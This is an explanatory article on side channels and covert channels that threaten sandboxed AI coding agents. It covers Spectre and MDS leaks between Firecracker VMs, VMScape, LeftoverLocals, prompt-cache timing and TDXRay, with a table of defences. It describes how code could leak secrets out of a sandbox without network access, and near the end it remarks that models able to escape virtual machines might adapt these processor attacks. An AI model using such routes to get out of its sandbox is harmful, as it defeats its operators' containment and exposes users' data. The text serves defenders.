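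A separate server costs money and makes the laptop's tools harder to use. For routine work on a trusted project, an up-to-date virtual machine on the laptop may be a reasonable compromise. If an agent tests software for security flaws or runs unattended for days on strangers' code, paying for a separate machine is a small burden compared with replacing every credential on the laptop.

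## Side channels through shared processors, graphics cards and caches

A developer who rents a server for one project also avoids sharing hardware with strangers' programs. Cloud providers often run sandboxes for several customers, called tenants, on one machine. Even if every sandbox works correctly, the tenants may share a processor, a graphics card or a cache of saved results. One tenant's activity changes the state of that component, which can make another tenant's programs run slightly faster or slower. The second tenant may learn something about the first tenant's data from this timing difference, without reading anything it isn't allowed to read.

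A program leaks information by accident through a side channel, whereas two programs cooperate to pass it through a covert channel. Suppose a malicious package finds a password in the project folder, but its sandbox has no network connection. To get the password out through a covert channel, the attacker must also control a program in another sandbox on the same machine. The package might then signal the password to that program by varying how it uses the processor. A network allowlist wouldn't stop this, because the package never opens a connection.

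### Work that the processor discards

Programs constantly choose between alternatives, such as accepting or rejecting a password. The processor may have to wait for data from memory before it knows which alternative applies. To save time, it predicts the choice from what happened before and starts on the likely alternative, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

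The discarded work may have loaded data into the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the processor doesn't undo that. Another program may be able to work out from the state of the cache what the work involved.

Researchers have known about these attacks since 2018. In Spectre attacks, the attacker influences the processor's predictions so that another program briefly handles secret data it would not otherwise have accessed. A related family of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), takes data from small buffers inside a processor core. The danger is greatest when two programs use one core at the same time, which many processors allow through simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

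The kernel can't block these leaks by refusing a system call, because the attack doesn't need one to get the secret data. Running code in a virtual machine with its own kernel doesn't solve the problem either, because the code still shares the physical processor with everything else on the machine.

### Leaks between Firecracker virtual machines

AWS says that one of its goals for Firecracker is to protect against covert channels. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested that protection in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023). They ran known demonstration attacks on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, both directly on the host and in Firecracker virtual machines, and compared the results.

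Firecracker itself added almost no protection. Whether data leaked depended mainly on the settings of the host's and guests' Linux kernels and on the processor's firmware, the built-in software that the manufacturer can update. The main findings were:

- One MDS attack worked between two virtual machines but not between ordinary programs on the host. Turning off SMT didn't stop it. A Linux setting on the host did, but AWS's set-up guide didn't mention that setting. Most versions of Linux turn it on by default.
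- One type of Spectre attack leaked data between virtual machines even with AWS's recommended protections. It also worked when the two machines took turns on a core, so turning off SMT wasn't enough.
- A second type of Spectre attack leaked data between virtual machines only when they used the same core simultaneously. The researchers suspected a Linux bug that left one protection off.
- The existing protections stopped a third type completely.

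These conditions were easier for an attacker than those in a well-run cloud service. The researchers kept older firmware because an update would have disabled a processor feature that some of their tests needed. For the Spectre tests between virtual machines, they also turned off address randomisation, a defence that makes it harder to predict where a program keeps things in memory. The MDS victims were demonstration programs that repeatedly handled the same data, rather than real customers' software.

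AWS told the researchers that extra measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker depends on firmware updates and secure operating systems, and planned to revise its guide. The results therefore matter most to companies that build their own agent service on Firecracker and assume that the virtual machine also prevents leaks through the processor.

Turning off SMT, which AWS recommends, can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%. A provider that sells short jobs could then serve 30% fewer customers with the same machines. According to Weissman and colleagues, AWS Lambda turns SMT off despite this loss, but its customers still take turns on the same processors.

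### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack that lets code inside a virtual machine read the memory of the program running that machine. They demonstrated it against unmodified QEMU, with default settings, on a host with an AMD Zen 4 processor. The attack read 32 bytes per second, and SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that it found and extracted a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

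At this speed, an attacker who had already found a 40-character token could read it in just over a second, but reading a transcript of one million bytes would take almost nine hours. An attack like this is therefore much better suited to stealing keys than to copying whole conversations or projects.

Linux already cleared the processor's predictions when switching between virtual machines or between processes. But a virtual machine runs in the same process as its hypervisor program, such as QEMU, so Linux did not clear the predictions when switching between the two. Predictions influenced by the virtual machine could then affect QEMU. In a forum comment, jcjgraf, who identified themselves as an author of the VMScape paper, names Firecracker as another program that shares a process with its virtual machine. Xen, another hypervisor, is not vulnerable because it treats the equivalent program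 as a separate virtual machine and clears the predictions when switching between virtual machines.

Accounts differ on the danger VMScape poses to other customers. jcjgraf, the better authority on what the researchers showed, says that it is not an attack between virtual machines. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, says that stolen encryption keys open a direct path to information in neighbouring virtual machines. What an attacker gains depends on what the hypervisor program keeps in its memory, so a credential proxy that runs on the host as a separate process should be safer from this attack than one built into the hypervisor program.

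The researchers told the manufacturers in June 2025, and Linux developers released a fix that clears the predictions after a guest has run and before the hypervisor program continues. According to the Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE*, machines with SMT may need another setting for full protection, and Linux warns administrators if that setting is missing.

The fix's slowdown depends on how often the processor switches between the guest and the hypervisor program. The ETH Zurich paper describes it as minimal in common situations, but *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant* (Gupta, 2025) reports larger slowdowns in some cases. Gupta, an engineer at Intel, measured network transfers between a guest and its host and found that they ranged from 12.5% slower to 3.5% faster than without the fix. Small gains in such tests are probably noise. With a lower-overhead fix that Gupta proposed for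 newer Intel processors, results ranged from 3.8% slower to 1.3% faster. Either fix would barely slow an agent that mostly waits for a model's reply, but might noticeably slow one that downloads large packages through a simulated network card.

Sources also differ on which Intel processors need the fix, though all agree that AMD's Zen processors do, from the first generation to the fifth. Root says the only vulnerable Intel processors are Coffee Lake models from 2017, whereas the Linux developers also list several other generations, including Alder Lake and newer. The Linux list covers more than the demonstration because it includes processors with related weaknesses. Administrators should go by the Linux list, and can check what the kernel reports for a particular machine.

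AMD said it would help Linux developers and hypervisor makers introduce fixes, according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*. jcjgraf explains that the problem wasn't classed as a hardware fault because processors could already clear their predictions, but software wasn't using that ability enough. The fix therefore came with a kernel update, which users could easily miss if they were watching only for updates from the processor's manufacturer.

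### Data left in graphics memory

Graphics cards do the calculations for many locally run models. Successive programs reuse small, fast areas of the card's own memory, called local memory. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that some cards did not clear these areas between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one program could read what another had left there, even if the two ran in separate containers.

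The second program received the data directly rather than inferring it, so this is not strictly a side channel. But the cause was similar, because two users shared hardware that kept traces of the first user's work.

On one large AMD card, a program could recover about 5.5 MB each time it read the leftover memory. With a model of seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), this added up to 181 MB for each question the victim asked. From that data, Sorensen and Khlaaf could reconstruct the model's reply with only a few wrong, missing or repeated words.

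The attacker needed permission to run programs on the same graphics card, which usually takes no special privileges. The attacker also needed a copy of the victim's model, so the attack worked only with models that anyone can download. To simplify their demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced part of the victim's software with a version that used local memory in a more standard way. They believed a more complex attack could have worked without this change.

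The flaw affected devices from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. On 1 February 2024, the fixes stood as follows:

| Manufacturer | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple | Had fixes in its A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable in a test on 10 January |
| AMD | Confirmed that its devices were still affected and was investigating what to do |
| Qualcomm | Had released a firmware update for some devices |
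| Imagination | Had released a fix to its customers in December 2023 |

Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers did not see the leak on the two Intel devices they tested. Nvidia may have had an advantage because earlier researchers had found memory leaks on its cards.

Clearing the memory has to be part of the same step as the calculation. Some AMD drivers cleared it afterwards with a separate program, so another program could run before the memory was cleared. Developers can also clear the memory in their own code, but the relevant code is often deep in libraries that few of them read.

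Cloud services were probably less exposed than shared desktops and servers. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large providers were unlikely to let customers share a graphics card unless they divided it physically, but couldn't confirm this. They observed the leak on Linux servers with several users. An agent on such a server could expose its user's conversations if the model and untrusted packages both had access to the same vulnerable card. Denying the sandbox access to the card would prevent this, and most test suites don't need a graphics card.

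### Reusing the opening of a prompt

Agent programs such as Codex resend the conversation after every tool call, so most of each request repeats the one before. The server can save time by storing its intermediate results for the repeated opening and reusing them, which is called prompt caching. This works because chat models process each token (a word or part of a word) using only the tokens before it, so two prompts that begin identically have the same results for their shared opening, whatever comes next.

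Suppose an agent sends 20,500 tokens, of which the first 20,000 were in its previous request. The server can process 10,000 tokens per second.

| Illustrative calculation | Tokens to process | Time before the reply can start |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 20,500 | 20,500 ÷ 10,000 = 2.05 seconds |
| With reuse of the opening | 500 | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 seconds |

Over 100 similar tool calls, reusing stored results would save about 200 seconds of processing. These numbers are invented and don't include network delays or the time to fetch the stored results.

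If several customers share one cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for such sharing in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of those, unrelated customers shared a cache.

The seven included OpenAI, but only for a model that converts text into numbers, typically for search. OpenAI fixed this before the audit came out. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models that the researchers tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. Gu and colleagues reported their results to the services in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

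The audit may have missed some caches. DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user, but the researchers could not detect it from response times. On services where they found shared caches, their method worked much less well for short prompts.

Timing could confirm a guess about a prompt, but the researchers could not use it to reconstruct an unknown one. One wrong token would have ruined the rest of an attempt, and each guess could enter the cache and spoil later tests. The researchers didn't rule out better attacks, particularly on standard forms in which only a name or another private detail varies.

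Many users' agent prompts start with the same instructions and tool descriptions, so a cache match on them would reveal little more than that somebody uses the same program. Private content comes later, after details such as the current folder. To confirm a guess about a private message, an outsider would also have to guess everything before it correctly. A colleague with access to the same project would find that easier, so a company may want separate organisation accounts for its sensitive departments, even if the service keeps different customers' caches apart.

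### Prompts inside encrypted virtual machines

The company that runs a server controls the host, so it is better placed than another customer to read a virtual machine's data. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that not even the host's operator can read it. AMD calls its version SEV, and Intel calls its version TDX. According to Root, the VMScape researchers confirmed that SEV gives additional protection against their attack.

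Encryption hides what is in memory but not necessarily which parts of it a program uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined what the host can still observe when a virtual machine runs under TDX. With a single recording, the researchers recovered users' prompts from the pattern of memory accesses that the model's software made as it divided the text into tokens.

So a provider that can't read a customer's memory may still be able to learn the customer's prompts. Hornetz and colleagues note that most services of this kind exclude such leaks from the threats they promise to handle, which leaves the problem to software developers. Developers can disguise the pattern of memory accesses for now, but the researchers think TDX and similar designs need to change in the long run.

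### Defences and their costs

Providers can clear a shared component between tenants or give each tenant a separate one. Clearing is usually cheaper, but it can't isolate two tenants who use the component at the same time.

| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear predictions and buffers when switching | VMScape and some MDS attacks | Some speed at each switch |
| Clear graphics memory as part of each program | Leftover data, as in LeftoverLocals | Some speed |
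| Turn off SMT | Many attacks between programs that use one core at the same time | Up to 30% of computing power |
| Reserve cores for one tenant | Leaks through the predictions and buffers of a shared core | Cores stand idle when the tenant has no work |
| Keep a separate prompt cache for each customer | Cache timing between customers | The server has to process common openings again |
| Use a dedicated machine | Leaks to other customers through that machine's hardware | The customer pays for the whole machine |

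Reserving cores works well for a virtual machine that runs for months. It is less practical for agents' sandboxes, which may last only seconds and spend much of that time waiting for the model. A provider that reserved a core for each sandbox would lose much of the savings from sharing machines.

Gu and colleagues expect per-user prompt caches to keep most of the benefit of reuse, because different users rarely send the same long opening. Users of the same agent program are an exception, since they share its standing instructions. But the server would process these instructions only once for each user, then reuse them for every later tool call while they stayed in the cache. In the example above, where reuse saved two seconds per call, separate caches would add at most two seconds to each user's first reply.

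A service could instead keep a shared cache and delay fast replies so that they look like slow ones. The provider would still save processing, but the customer would lose the gain in speed. That makes little sense for agents because they call the model often.

A dedicated machine doesn't separate the developer's own programs from each other. A malicious package running in a virtual machine on a dedicated Linux server still shares a processor with the host. A dedicated machine for the agent also doesn't affect caches on the model server, which belongs to another company.

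### How much these leaks matter for agents

For a developer working alone, readable files are a much greater danger than side channels. A malicious package that can open the cloud credential file does not need to spend 18 minutes exploiting the processor's predictions. Root makes the same argument about malware on personal computers, which can usually steal data in simpler ways.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares five types of sandbox, leaves out processor side channels because it assumes that a single operator uses the machine. That assumption is reasonable for a laptop or a company's own test server, but not for a service that runs code from many customers on the same machine.

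Researchers produced the Firecracker, VMScape, LeftoverLocals and TDXRay results in their own tests, with victims they controlled. The prompt caching audit found cache sharing in real commercial services, but its researchers did not obtain anyone else's prompts. By contrast, criminals' malware took the OpenClaw user's files, and the altered tj-actions component exposed real projects' secrets.

Side channels matter more as easier ways to reach data are blocked. If a service gives each customer a virtual machine that holds no credentials and has well-designed network limits, shared hardware may be one of the few ways left to reach another customer's data. These attacks require expertise, but that is less reassuring than it once was, because models that can escape from virtual machines may also be able to adapt published processor attacks.

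A developer with a laptop should therefore first restrict which files the agent can read, and also install kernel and firmware updates, which are worth having anyway. A company that runs agents for many customers also needs to check the processor settings on every host, including those a set-up guide leaves out, and ask its model provider who shares the company's prompt cache. For customers with especially sensitive data, a dedicated machine may be cheaper than proving that a shared one doesn't leak.
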